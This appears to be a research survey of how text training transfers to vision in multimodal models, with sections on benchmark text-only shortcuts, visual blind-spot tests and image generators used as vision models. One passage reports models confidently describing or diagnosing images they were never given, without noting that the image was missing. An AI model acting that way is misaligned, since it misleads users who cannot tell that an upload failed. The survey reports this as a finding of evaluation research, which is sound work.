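Han and colleagues compared their own text-only models with three image networks in this way, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Agreement generally rose as they increased the share of code, mathematics and science in the training text to 75%, but fell when the text contained nothing else. They suggest that a model trained only on such text lacks the vocabulary for everyday things. The hypothesis predicts agreement, but agreement is weak evidence of transfer, because two models can both group ducks with ships, or both group them with tigers, even if neither can do the other's tasks.

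### Which texts help with which visual questions

A more direct test is to train language models on different text, attach the same vision encoder to each and compare the results. Han and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Oxford, did this in more than 100 experiments that took 500,000 GPU-hours. They trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion weights, most of them on up to 100 billion tokens of text. Most comparisons used models with 3 billion weights trained on 30 billion tokens. They then added a CLIP-style vision encoder and a projector to each model, and trained it on a million captioned pictures followed by 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which came with a picture. Because this second stage was the same for every model, differences in the final scores should come from the text.

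The tests were 16 sets of questions about pictures, in four groups: general questions about everyday scenes; science and mathematics questions with diagrams; reading text and charts; and "vision-centric" questions about counting, depth, spatial relations and visual puzzles. Bigger models and more text raised scores in all four groups, but unevenly. Scores for reading text and charts depended much more on the size of the model than on the amount of text. On the vision-centric questions, small models soon stopped benefiting from more text, while the largest kept improving.

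Han and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a single source of text, such as law, food, code or literature. The models that did best on the vision-centric questions, all scoring above 42%, had trained either on text full of reasoning (code, mathematics and academic papers) or on text that describes how things look (writing on the arts and food). The model trained on a general crawl of the web did best on everyday scenes and on reading.

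Han and colleagues then used another language model to label passages by content and varied the share of each kind from 0% to 100%. Average scores rose with the share of reasoning passages until it reached about 75% of the text. Descriptions of the visible world helped at first, but their benefit levelled off quickly. In a finer search, the best mixture had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, and scored 32.7%, only two points more than the worst. They used a single random seed throughout, so their results can't show how much of a one-point difference is due to chance.

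**Perception and reasoning.** Han and colleagues conclude that what a language model learns about vision from text (its visual prior) has at least two parts, one that helps it reason about what is in a picture and one that helps it perceive what is there. Across 105 models, those that did well on everyday scenes tended to do well on reading (a rank correlation of 0.37), and those that did well on science questions tended to do well on vision-centric ones (0.33). Correlations between these two pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. These correlations are weak evidence for two separate parts, but other results also support the distinction. When Han and colleagues swapped in two other vision encoders, more reasoning text still improved scores on the reasoning-heavy questions by about the same amount, whereas perception scores changed differently with each encoder.

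Removing the perception examples from the instruction data also hurt performance on reading and everyday scenes most, while removing the reasoning examples did little harm. The comparison is uneven because there were 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples.

The reasoning that transferred was also of modest quality. Han and colleagues prompted the models to explain their answers and used another language model to judge the explanations. The share judged logically sound rose from 4.5% with no code in the training text to 9.5% with only code. The explanations also became more than six times as long, so part of what transferred may have been a tendency to write out steps.

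As a final check, they trained two models with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had been best for language, with about 33% reasoning text. The other used a "balanced" mixture with 52% reasoning text, achieved mostly by replacing literature and web pages with code and mathematics.

| Questions about pictures | Best mixture for language | Balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|
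| Everyday scenes | 46.9% | 49.6% |
| Reading text and charts | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| Science and mathematics | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| Vision-centric | 46.3% | 46.6% |
| Overall | 37.3% | 38.6% |

The balanced mixture had the best overall score, as expected from the smaller experiments. More reasoning text was expected to help most with science and vision-centric questions, but scores on those improved by less than a point. The larger gains were on everyday scenes and reading, which were supposed to depend on perception. The balanced model was also slightly better at text tasks by the end of training, so it may simply have been a better language model. The choice of text still affects visual scores at this size, but the division between kinds of text and kinds of visual ability no longer holds.

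### Adding text to a fixed amount of visual training

Han and colleagues added vision to language models that were already trained. Three studies in 2026 instead trained transformers on text and images together from random weights, which makes it possible to measure how each kind of data affects what a model learns about the other. The studies are *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, March), *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, July) and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (August). Some of their models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks and send each token through only a few of them, so only some of the model's weights are active for each token.

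| Study | Active weights | Largest training run | How pictures enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 1.5 billion in most tests | 520 billion text tokens and 520 billion others | Usually a frozen encoder, SigLIP 2 |
| Wu and colleagues | 71 million to 3 billion | 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal | Patches, with no encoder |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | 1.5 billion in most tests | 2 trillion tokens of all kinds | Usually a frozen encoder, SigLIP 2 |

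In the August study, researchers at Meta and Oxford gave every model 50 billion tokens of visual training and between 12.5 and 200 billion tokens of ordinary web text. After the same fine-tuning, scores on all four groups of visual questions rose with each increase in text. This is the clearest evidence of transfer from text to vision because the visual training was the same, although the models with more text trained for longer in total.

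Another experiment in the same study removed that advantage by training every model on a trillion tokens, so more text meant fewer pictures. The tokens not used for text were split equally between describing pictures and generating them.

| Text | Describing pictures | Generating pictures | Text benchmarks | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 41.9% | 32.7% |
| 30% | 35% | 35% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
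| 50% | 25% | 25% | 46.6% | 37.0% |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 47.0% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 48.1% | 35.8% |

The model in the fourth row had a third as much training in describing pictures as the model in the first row, but it scored more than 5 points higher on questions about them. With fewer descriptions than that, the score fell, to 37.0% when they made up 10% of the training and to 35.8% at 5%. Similarly, Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and 80 billion tokens of plain text did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions. Text also helped a model predict what a robot's camera would show after a given movement, although video helped more.

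Visual questions can overstate how much text contributes, because the answers are in words and a model can guess some of them without using the picture. A fairer test is how well a model learns to generate pictures without a text prompt. In the August study, adding text improved this too. Tong and colleagues had suggested that text helps with generating pictures by helping a model understand the prompt, but that can't explain an improvement when there is no prompt.

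At least some of the benefit to picture generation must come from something other than learning from text how the world looks. In the August study, artificial text in which every "word" is one letter repeated a few times improved picture generation more than real web text did, even though it contains no information about the world. The cause may be the way a second, easy task steers the training of shared weights. Knowledge from text is still the most likely explanation for the benefit on visual questions about science or history, as it was when Frozen, the 2021 DeepMind system, named the Wright brothers.

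### Adding pictures to a fixed amount of text

Learning from images affects a model's ability with text less than the reverse, and it helps in some cases and hurts in others. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other material. Adding silent video left perplexity on web text unchanged or slightly better, while adding captioned pictures made it slightly worse. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, all the additions made perplexity slightly worse. They attribute the harm to the captions, whose language differs from ordinary prose, and their explanation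 is supported by the finding that the kinds of caption least like the web text did the most harm.

The August study found the same slight decline with captioned pictures, but it also found a decline that captions are unlikely to explain. When a model trained mainly on generating photographs without text prompts, its perplexity on text rose by 0.075. With video, it rose by 0.052. Both increases are very small, since perplexities in the study's longer runs were between about 12 and 19. Training on plain single-colour backgrounds lowered perplexity by 0.211. A model can learn nothing about language or the world from a blank red square, so a fall in perplexity after visual training is not in itself evidence that knowledge has transferred.

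The network's design mattered as much as the pictures. The 0.211 fall in perplexity came from a transformer in which text and pictures share self-attention but have separate versions of the small network that follows it. Perplexity rose by 0.272 when the two media shared everything, and hardly changed when they shared nothing. A finding that pictures interfere with language is therefore a finding about the design tested. Even the better design still showed the small losses with real photographs and video.

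Wu and colleagues calculated how much extra computation would offset these losses. Suppose a developer wants a model that handles pictures and still predicts text as well as an existing text-only model. If the multimodal tokens amount to 10% of the text tokens, training the new model takes about 4.7% more computation in total than training the text-only one. At 30%, it takes 16.9% more. The multimodal tokens evidently help the model predict text, because otherwise the developer would need the full 30% more computation. Some of this benefit may come from the words in those tokens rather than the pictures.

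### Mazes and maps described in words

On average, training on pictures made little difference to how well Wu and colleagues' models did on 16 text benchmarks. The exception was SpatialEval, whose text-only questions describe a maze or map and ask about routes and positions. If training on pictures improves a model's answers to such questions, that is transfer from vision to text in the strict sense.

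For the largest model, with 3 billion active weights, the final scores support this. But they jump about during training. Without pictures, the model scored 40.3% after 225 billion tokens and 36.0% after 250 billion, which is where the comparison ends. Averaging the last four checkpoints of each run, from the scores that Wu and colleagues list, gives a steadier picture:

| Multimodal training | 16 text benchmarks | Text-only SpatialEval, final | Text-only SpatialEval, last four checkpoints |
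|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 36.0% | 38.1% |
| 25 billion tokens | 45.5% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 50 billion tokens | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.6% |
| 75 billion tokens | 46.0% | 41.4% | 42.1% |

The model trained on the most pictures gained about 4 points, somewhat less than the final scores suggest. The model trained on 50 billion multimodal tokens did slightly worse than the one trained on none, which is hard to explain if pictures steadily improve a model's sense of space.

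Wu and colleagues also report that the advantage grows with model size, but their figures do not rise steadily. From the smallest of the six models to the largest, 75 billion multimodal tokens made a difference of −0.3, 2.3, 6.0, 9.1, 0.4 and 5.5 points. Five of the six differences are positive, so there is probably a real effect.

Even if the effect is real, it might not come from the pictures. The multimodal data consisted of captions and of web documents that mix text with images, and the models also trained on the words in both. Statements that one thing is to the left of another may be more common in captions than in other text. Training a model on the same captions and documents with the pictures removed would show whether the pictures contributed to the effect, but Wu and colleagues did not report such a test.

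### Starting with pictures or adding them later

In the early 2020s, experiments such as Flamingo's seemed to favour joining a trained language model to a trained vision encoder. The August study favours training on text and images together from the start. In its most striking experiment, models trained on text alone for up to 800 billion tokens of a trillion-token budget before images were added. The later the images were added, the worse the models did on most visual tests. But models that started on images later also saw far fewer of them, because images made up half of the remaining budget. The earliest start allowed 500 billion tokens of images and the latest allowed 100 billion.

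A larger comparison in the same study avoids this problem. It used two models, each with 13.5 billion weights (1.5 billion active), and trained each on 2 trillion tokens, including the same number of visual tokens. One model received the visual tokens throughout training, the other only in the last 40%. The early model scored 41.4% on visual questions and the late one 40.7%. On text benchmarks, they scored 52.9% and 51.8%. An early start seems to help, but only by about a point, much less than in the first experiment.

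The researchers also gave several models the same amount of visual training after different amounts of text training, and measured how much of each model's attention went to the picture. Models with more prior text training attended to the picture less and relied more on the surrounding words. The researchers call this "vision laziness". It might help explain why a multimodal model can contain an encoder that distinguishes two kinds of aircraft and still give the wrong name, although they did not test that.

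### From a few billion weights to a trillion

The largest models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* have 13.5 billion weights. The researchers note that leading models may have more than a trillion, about 75 times as many, and that nobody has tested their conclusions at that size. Text and pictures should compete less in a larger network, which has more capacity for both, but such a network may also learn enough from pictures alone to need less help from text.

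Scaling laws, which describe how the best model size and amount of data grow with computation, offer a way to extrapolate, but two of the 2026 studies disagree. In Tong and colleagues' standard transformers, the ideal number of text tokens grows with computation to the power 0.53, and the ideal number of visual tokens to the power 0.63. Expressed in terms of the number of weights *N*, the ratio between them grows as

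$$\frac{D_{\text{vision}}}{D_{\text{text}}} \propto N^{\,0.63/0.37 \,-\, 0.53/0.47} \approx N^{0.57}$$

A model with a trillion weights would then need 51 times as many visual tokens per text token as a model with a billion. With mixtures of experts, the exponents are closer together and the factor falls to about 10. Wu and colleagues, who also used mixtures of experts, found hardly any difference between the media, with an exponent of about 0.35 for text and between 0.31 and 0.38 for multimodal data.

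Tong and colleagues' visual loss measures how well a model generates pictures, while Wu and colleagues' measures how well it predicts the words that go with them. The need for so much more visual data may therefore apply only to generating pictures, not to understanding them. But the two studies' exponents for text also disagree (Tong and colleagues' is 0.59 in mixtures of experts), which suggests that extrapolating either set by a factor of 100 or more is unsafe.

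Transfer from text to visual questions is the finding most likely to generalise. It appears whether developers add vision to a finished language model or train on text and images together, and it holds across several kinds of encoder and very different model sizes. In the trillion-token runs, more text raised scores on visual questions by about 5 points, while a better choice of text raised them by 1 or 2. The evidence for transfer from images to text is much weaker. Training on images barely changes general text ability, and the one sizeable gain, on spatial questions, comes from a single noisy benchmark. A forecaster who sees a language model improve at text can reasonably expect some improvement on questions that require reasoning about a picture. For fine perception, such as reading small print or telling two similar birds apart, the vision encoder and the visual training data are probably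 better guides than text ability.

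## How much of a visual test score comes from looking at the image

Suppose a test question shows a photograph with the text "What is this emperor penguin balancing its egg on?" The options are (A) its feet, (B) a nest of pebbles, (C) a tree branch and (D) its beak. A language model can answer correctly without the photograph. The word "balancing" counts against the nest, because an egg in a nest needs no balancing. The branch and the beak are ruled out because an egg would soon roll off them. Many texts also mention that emperor penguins keep their eggs on their feet, so a model trained on those texts can answer without either clue.

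Most of the evidence that training on text helps with images comes from scores on visual questions. If many of those questions resemble the one about the penguin, training on more text could raise the scores just by improving the model's guesses.

### The same questions with and without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave the questions from six benchmarks to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro), both with the images and without them. Three of the benchmarks were general: MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions in 30 subjects, and two sets of questions about videos. The others covered radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and medicine (MedXpertQA-MM). The prompt did not mention that the images were missing. The researchers define a "mirage score" as

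$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}}$$

The models' reported average scores ranged from 70% to 80%. Averages for the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 47.9 / 76.0, or 63%. That does not mean that 63% of its performance came from understanding the text. The questions had four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, and a model that learned nothing from the text would still have a mirage score of 25 / 76.0, or 33%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives a fairer figure:

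$$\frac{47.9 - 25}{76.0 - 25} = \frac{22.9}{51.0} \approx 45\%$$

The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, whose questions are yes-or-no. A model that scored 80% with the images could get a mirage score of 62.5% by guessing at random without them. The next table applies the correction to two models on the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues list the number of correct answers. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question, so random guessing would score 20%.

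| Model and benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

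By Asadi and colleagues' counts, images added almost 37 points to Gemini 3 Pro's 32.1% accuracy on MicroVQA. This contradicts their statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.1 with images and lower without images on all three benchmarks, so a high score doesn't always mean heavy reliance on text.

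A mirage score measures what a model can do without the image. It does not show how the model reached its answer when it had the image, because a model that could have guessed "its feet" may still have used the photograph.

The most extreme result came from a model that could not accept images. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have learned which findings are common and how the benchmark's makers tend to write questions and answers, so beating radiologists on this benchmark does not show that a model can read X-rays.

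### Descriptions of absent images

Models often describe images they haven't been given. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories such as X-rays, birds and handwriting, and sent them to models with no image attached. On average, the leading models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning that the picture was missing or expressing doubt. Adding a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised that rate to 90–100% for most models.

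With no image attached, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked the same question about tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and refusals combined. A detailed description is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image, and a user may not find out if an upload fails.

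GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that models work differently when the prompt implies that there is an image. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which could also have lowered its scores. Still, benchmark designers who ask models to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the image will probably miss some.

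### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of each of the three benchmarks. This rule also removes lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), so the loss of 75% of MMMU-Pro is less striking than it looks. The rule also tends to keep questions where the most likely answer from the text is wrong. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions even with the images, which is below the score expected from random guessing.

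*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the role of luck by giving five models each question eight times without its image. It removed questions with average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. This eliminated 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Accuracy without images was highest on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, at 66.7%, and was 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro was built by filtering out questions that text-only models could answer, yet GPT-5.1 still got nearly half of the remaining ones right without images, so such filtering evidently has to be repeated as models improve.

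Yuan and colleagues also removed questions that nearly every model got right and questions with faulty answers or wording, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points. It fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on questions that need expert knowledge, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic puzzles. Removing easy questions lowers any score, so part of this fall is automatic. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A forecaster can therefore trust the ranking more than the scores, as with the new ImageNet test pictures in 2019.

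Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, went further and asked what each question requires. They took 3,000 questions that people could answer from the full version. They gave one group of annotators only the image and the answer options, and another group only the question and the options. If most of a group answered correctly, the researchers counted that input as sufficient, which gave four types of question:

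| Type | Sufficient input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Either the image or the question | The capital of Wyoming, with a map that highlights the state |
| Textual-dominant | The question | The colour of a pavement |
| Visual-dominant | The image | The type of shoes a man is wearing |
| Synergistic | Only both together | The colour of the chair next to the blue couch |

People can guess that a pavement is grey without seeing the image. For the chair question, they need the text to know which object to look at and the image to see its colour.

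Employing annotators for every benchmark would be expensive, so the researchers also built an automatic method. It uses models' answers under four conditions (both inputs, image only, question only, and options only) and an estimate of the information in each input. It agreed with the human labels on 61% of questions, compared with 42% for a method that only compared the models' accuracies across the conditions and 25% expected from random labelling. The automatic method is therefore good enough to give a rough picture of a benchmark, but not to classify individual questions. The human labels also depend on what the annotators knew. For example, one question counts as textual-dominant only for people who know which chemical cycle produces oxaloacetate.

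### Training on visual questions without the images

The text of training questions can also raise visual scores. Han and colleagues took the two models they had trained on a trillion tokens of text each and trained them on visual questions with the images withheld, before the usual training with images. This extra stage raised each model's overall visual score by about 0.9 points. That is two-thirds of the original gap between the two models, which Han and colleagues had attributed to a better choice of text.

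Scores on science and mathematics questions rose by about 2 points, while scores on reading text and charts fell by about 1. Han and colleagues suggest that the extra training stage teaches the model the format of the questions, so it can concentrate on the images in later training, and also helps it draw on what it learned from text. The fall in reading scores favours the second explanation, because knowing the format should have raised those scores too. They advise against making the method standard, because it encourages models to answer questions about images they have not received.

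So an improvement of a point or so on visual questions is weak evidence of better vision. The gains of 5 points or more from additional text in the 2026 experiments are stronger evidence, but this problem affects all of those scores too.

### Tests that need the image

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by using plain shapes on a blank background. Its benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross, judging whether two circles overlap, and naming the letter inside a red ring. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes BlindTest's aim as preventing models from relying on context or language.

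On a test of simple visual tasks, such as judging circles and line crossings, four leading models of 2024 averaged 58.1%, where chance is 24% and the researchers expected people to score 100%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.8%. Most models did much better when the shapes were further apart. Linear probes on the vision encoders of two small models solved the circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoders had captured the necessary detail but the language models failed to use it. LLaVA likewise failed to name objects that its encoder could distinguish.

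Even in BlindTest, a model could answer some questions from habit, for example by saying "five" when the circles overlap like the Olympic rings. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested for such habits in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They altered images of familiar things, adding a third leg to a bird, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra row to a chessboard, and asked five models to count the legs, stripes or rows.

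All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar fact. For birds with an extra leg, accuracy was 1%. The perfect scores on ordinary pictures were therefore almost no evidence of whether the models could count what the pictures showed.

It is less clear that the habit came from text, because nearly all the birds in training photographs also have two legs. Writing the subject's name on the altered picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, which suggests that language contributed. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so visual context also prompted the familiar answer. Models made similar errors in grids that Vo and colleagues had invented, where they often answered as if an odd cell matched its neighbours, and no fact learned from text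 could explain those errors.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tests skills that children acquire early, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the odd one out. It leaves out pictures that contain much text or require cultural knowledge, and two experts checked that each answer followed from the picture. About two-thirds of the 388 questions have no answer options, so a model can't find the answer by elimination. Adults scored 94.1% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. No model scored above 20.5% at counting blocks in a 3D stack, which people did perfectly.

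A low score on BabyVision might partly reflect the difficulty of putting a visual answer into words. People often solve a maze by drawing a line through it, but the models had to describe the route or say where it ended.

The BlindTest results date from 2024 and those on altered pictures from 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro has since had successors, so none of these results shows how well models see in December 2026. On the filtered questions of MMGist, which is somewhat more recent, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.4% for visual perception and 40.4% for visual logic. Yuan and colleagues also varied how much five models reasoned before answering. Going from low to high effort raised average scores on science and mathematics from 38.9% to 49.1%, but on perception only from 59.2% to 60.7%. The models tested on BlindTest in 2024 gained nothing from longer reasoning. Better reasoning in words does not seem to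 make up for details that a model misses in the image.

### Separating language from sight

Using language and general knowledge to interpret an image is legitimate. A person reading a half-hidden street sign fills in the missing letters because they know the street names, and a radiologist reads an X-ray better after hearing the patient's symptoms. A model that assumes birds have two legs will be right about nearly every real bird. Asadi and colleagues accept that models use images and that many high scores are valid.

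The trouble starts when someone treats the combined score as a measure of vision, or of what has transferred to it. Suppose a model scores 60% on visual questions with the images and 40% without them. Its successor, trained on more text, scores 70% and 50%. The new model really is better at answering such questions, but the image still adds only 20 points. The improvement gives a forecaster little reason to expect progress on BlindTest or on altered pictures. (The subtraction is only approximate, because the new model may now answer from text some questions that the old one answered from the image.)

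Several controls help to separate the two:

- Run the test without images, using the same prompt, and compare the result with chance as well as with the normal score.
- Run it with the answer options alone, to find out whether the right answers stand out.
- Alter the images so that the familiar answer is wrong.
- When the claim is about training, train a second model on the same words with the pictures blacked out, as the makers of Frozen did in 2021.
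- Train a probe on the vision encoder, to find out whether a missing detail was lost there or in the language model.

Researchers need to repeat the first two checks for each new model. Published questions tend to end up in training data, and a model that has memorised an answer can answer without the image or a clue.

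## Image and video generators as general vision models, 2025 to 2026

The models tested on BabyVision had to describe a route through a maze in words, but an image generator can draw it. Many other visual answers can also be pictures. A segmentation mask uses one colour per class, and a depth map uses colours to represent distances. The direction a surface faces has three components, which fit a pixel's red, green and blue values. A model that edits pictures on written request could therefore, in principle, do all these tasks without a separate head for each. Its answers would also be hard to guess from the question, because the wording does not reveal where an object's edges are.

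Most image and video generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to a captioned picture or video, and the network learns to remove the noise. To make a new image or video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt.

### Veo 3 without extra training

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, then examined the eight-second video it produced. They tried 62 tasks, from finding edges to rolling a burrito, made 12 videos for each and judged how many succeeded. They took any success as a sign that the model has the ability, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable.

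They also measured seven tasks more carefully, with up to ten attempts at each example. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialised network. On 50 easy photographs with one to three large objects, it outlined the objects with an mIoU of 0.74, about the same as Google's image generator Nano Banana (0.73). It solved 78% of mazes on a 5 by 5 grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which was announced five months earlier.

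These figures count only the best of the ten attempts. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved one in seven on a single attempt would solve nearly 80% of them within ten. The segmentation score also uses only the best frame of each video. Each video has 192 frames, so the 0.74 comes from the best of up to 1,920 pictures, chosen by comparing them with the true answer, which a user would not have.

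The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. Asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the segmentation score from 0.66 to 0.74, perhaps because green screens are common in videos. On a task of completing a symmetrical pattern, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by up to 64 percentage points.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, were more sceptical, concluding that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, covers 12 kinds of reasoning problem. They generated six videos per problem and rated the results good, moderate or bad. Veo 3 could zoom in on a conspicuous handbag and follow a short path. It failed almost every time on long routes with many branches, lost track of small objects in clutter, and folded flat patterns into solids whose faces were misaligned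 or passed through each other.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the first counts one success in 12 attempts as evidence of an ability, while the second assesses whether the model is reliable. Both rely largely on the researchers' own judgement of the videos, and MME-CoF has only a handful of problems in some categories.

### How Vision Banana turns colours into measurements

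A plausible depth map can't be scored if the generator drew it in arbitrary colours, because nobody knows what distance each colour represents. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training Google's Nano Banana Pro to follow exact colour codes, producing a model called Vision Banana. They continued its ordinary training on image generation and mixed in a very small share of vision tasks. The segmentation examples were pictures from the web labelled by Google's own models, and the examples for depth and surface directions came from computer-rendered scenes. None came from the training sets of the benchmarks used for testing.

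The prompt names the classes and their colours. Suppose it assigns (255, 165, 0), an orange, to a cat's ears, (0, 0, 255) to an exit sign and (125, 0, 125) to the background. The model draws the mask, and one pixel comes out as (240, 150, 20), which is none of these. A short program then finds the nearest listed colour. The distance to the ears' orange is

$$\sqrt{(255-240)^2 + (165-150)^2 + (0-20)^2} = \sqrt{850} \approx 29$$

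The distance is 216 to the background's colour and 368 to the sign's, so the pixel belongs to the ears.

Separating objects of the same class is harder because nobody knows in advance how many colours will be needed, so the prompt sets only the background colour and the model picks a different colour for each object. The program then groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and discards tiny groups as noise.

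Depth needs a code that covers every distance from zero to infinity. Vision Banana's code first squeezes a distance *d*, in metres, into a number between 0 and 1. With the settings that Gabeur and colleagues chose, their formula simplifies to

$$f = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2}$$

The number *f* marks a position on a path of colours that runs from black to white along the edges of the cube formed by all red, green and blue values. Such a path has many more distinguishable steps than 256 shades of grey. To decode a pixel, the program finds the nearest point on the path and reverses the formula:

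$$d = 10\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-f}} - 1\right)$$

If the nearest point is halfway along, *f* is 0.5 and the distance is 10 × (1.414 − 1), or about 4.1 metres. A slight error in colour that gave 0.51 would change this to 4.3 metres. Far from the camera, the same error changes the distance much more, because 0.98 stands for 61 metres and 0.99 for 90. The code is less precise at long range so that it can be more precise nearby, where a robot would need it.

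### Zero-shot rivals and networks trained on the benchmark

The main rival in segmentation is SAM 3, Meta's specialised network for outlining the objects that a short phrase names. In the table below, the RefCOCOg and ReasonSeg scores are variants of intersection over union (IoU). The score in the last row combines mask quality with how well the model judges whether the object is present.

| Benchmark | Vision Banana | Best zero-shot rival | Best network trained on the benchmark |
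|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes: street scenes, 19 classes | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
| RefCOCOg: objects described in a phrase | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| ReasonSeg: descriptions that need reasoning | 79.3 (with Gemini) | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 65.0 (LISA) |
| SA-Co/Gold: all objects that match a phrase | 47.5 (with Gemini) | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama) |

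On Cityscapes, Vision Banana scores nearly 5 points higher than SAM 3 but more than 14 points lower than a network trained on Cityscapes' own labelled street images. The claim that it is "better than the leading specialist" is therefore true only of the comparison with SAM 3. A city with labelled images of its own streets would still segment them better with the kind of network in the last column.

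Vision Banana's large lead on SA-Co/Gold comes mostly from Gemini. Most of the benchmark's questions name something not in the picture, and Vision Banana did not learn to return an empty mask, so a Gemini model first decided whether the object was there. The final score is a mask score multiplied by a presence score, which measures how good those decisions are. For Vision Banana this is 56.0 × 0.84, or about 47. DINO-X, an earlier detector, has nearly the same mask score, 55.2, but a presence score of only 0.38, which gives it 21.3. With Gemini's 0.84 it would have scored about 46. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier systems would gain from the same help.

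Vision Banana also made its own errors, such as merging several post boxes into one object or splitting "the crowd" into individual people. Some of its lost marks were less deserved, because SAM models had helped produce the benchmark's reference masks. Vision Banana's masks tended to be slightly smaller and finer than these, which lowers its score at strict thresholds.

In depth estimation, the rival is Depth Anything 3, a specialised network. The scores are δ1, so higher is better.

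| Dataset | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYU (indoor) | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE (indoor) | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI (driving) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 |

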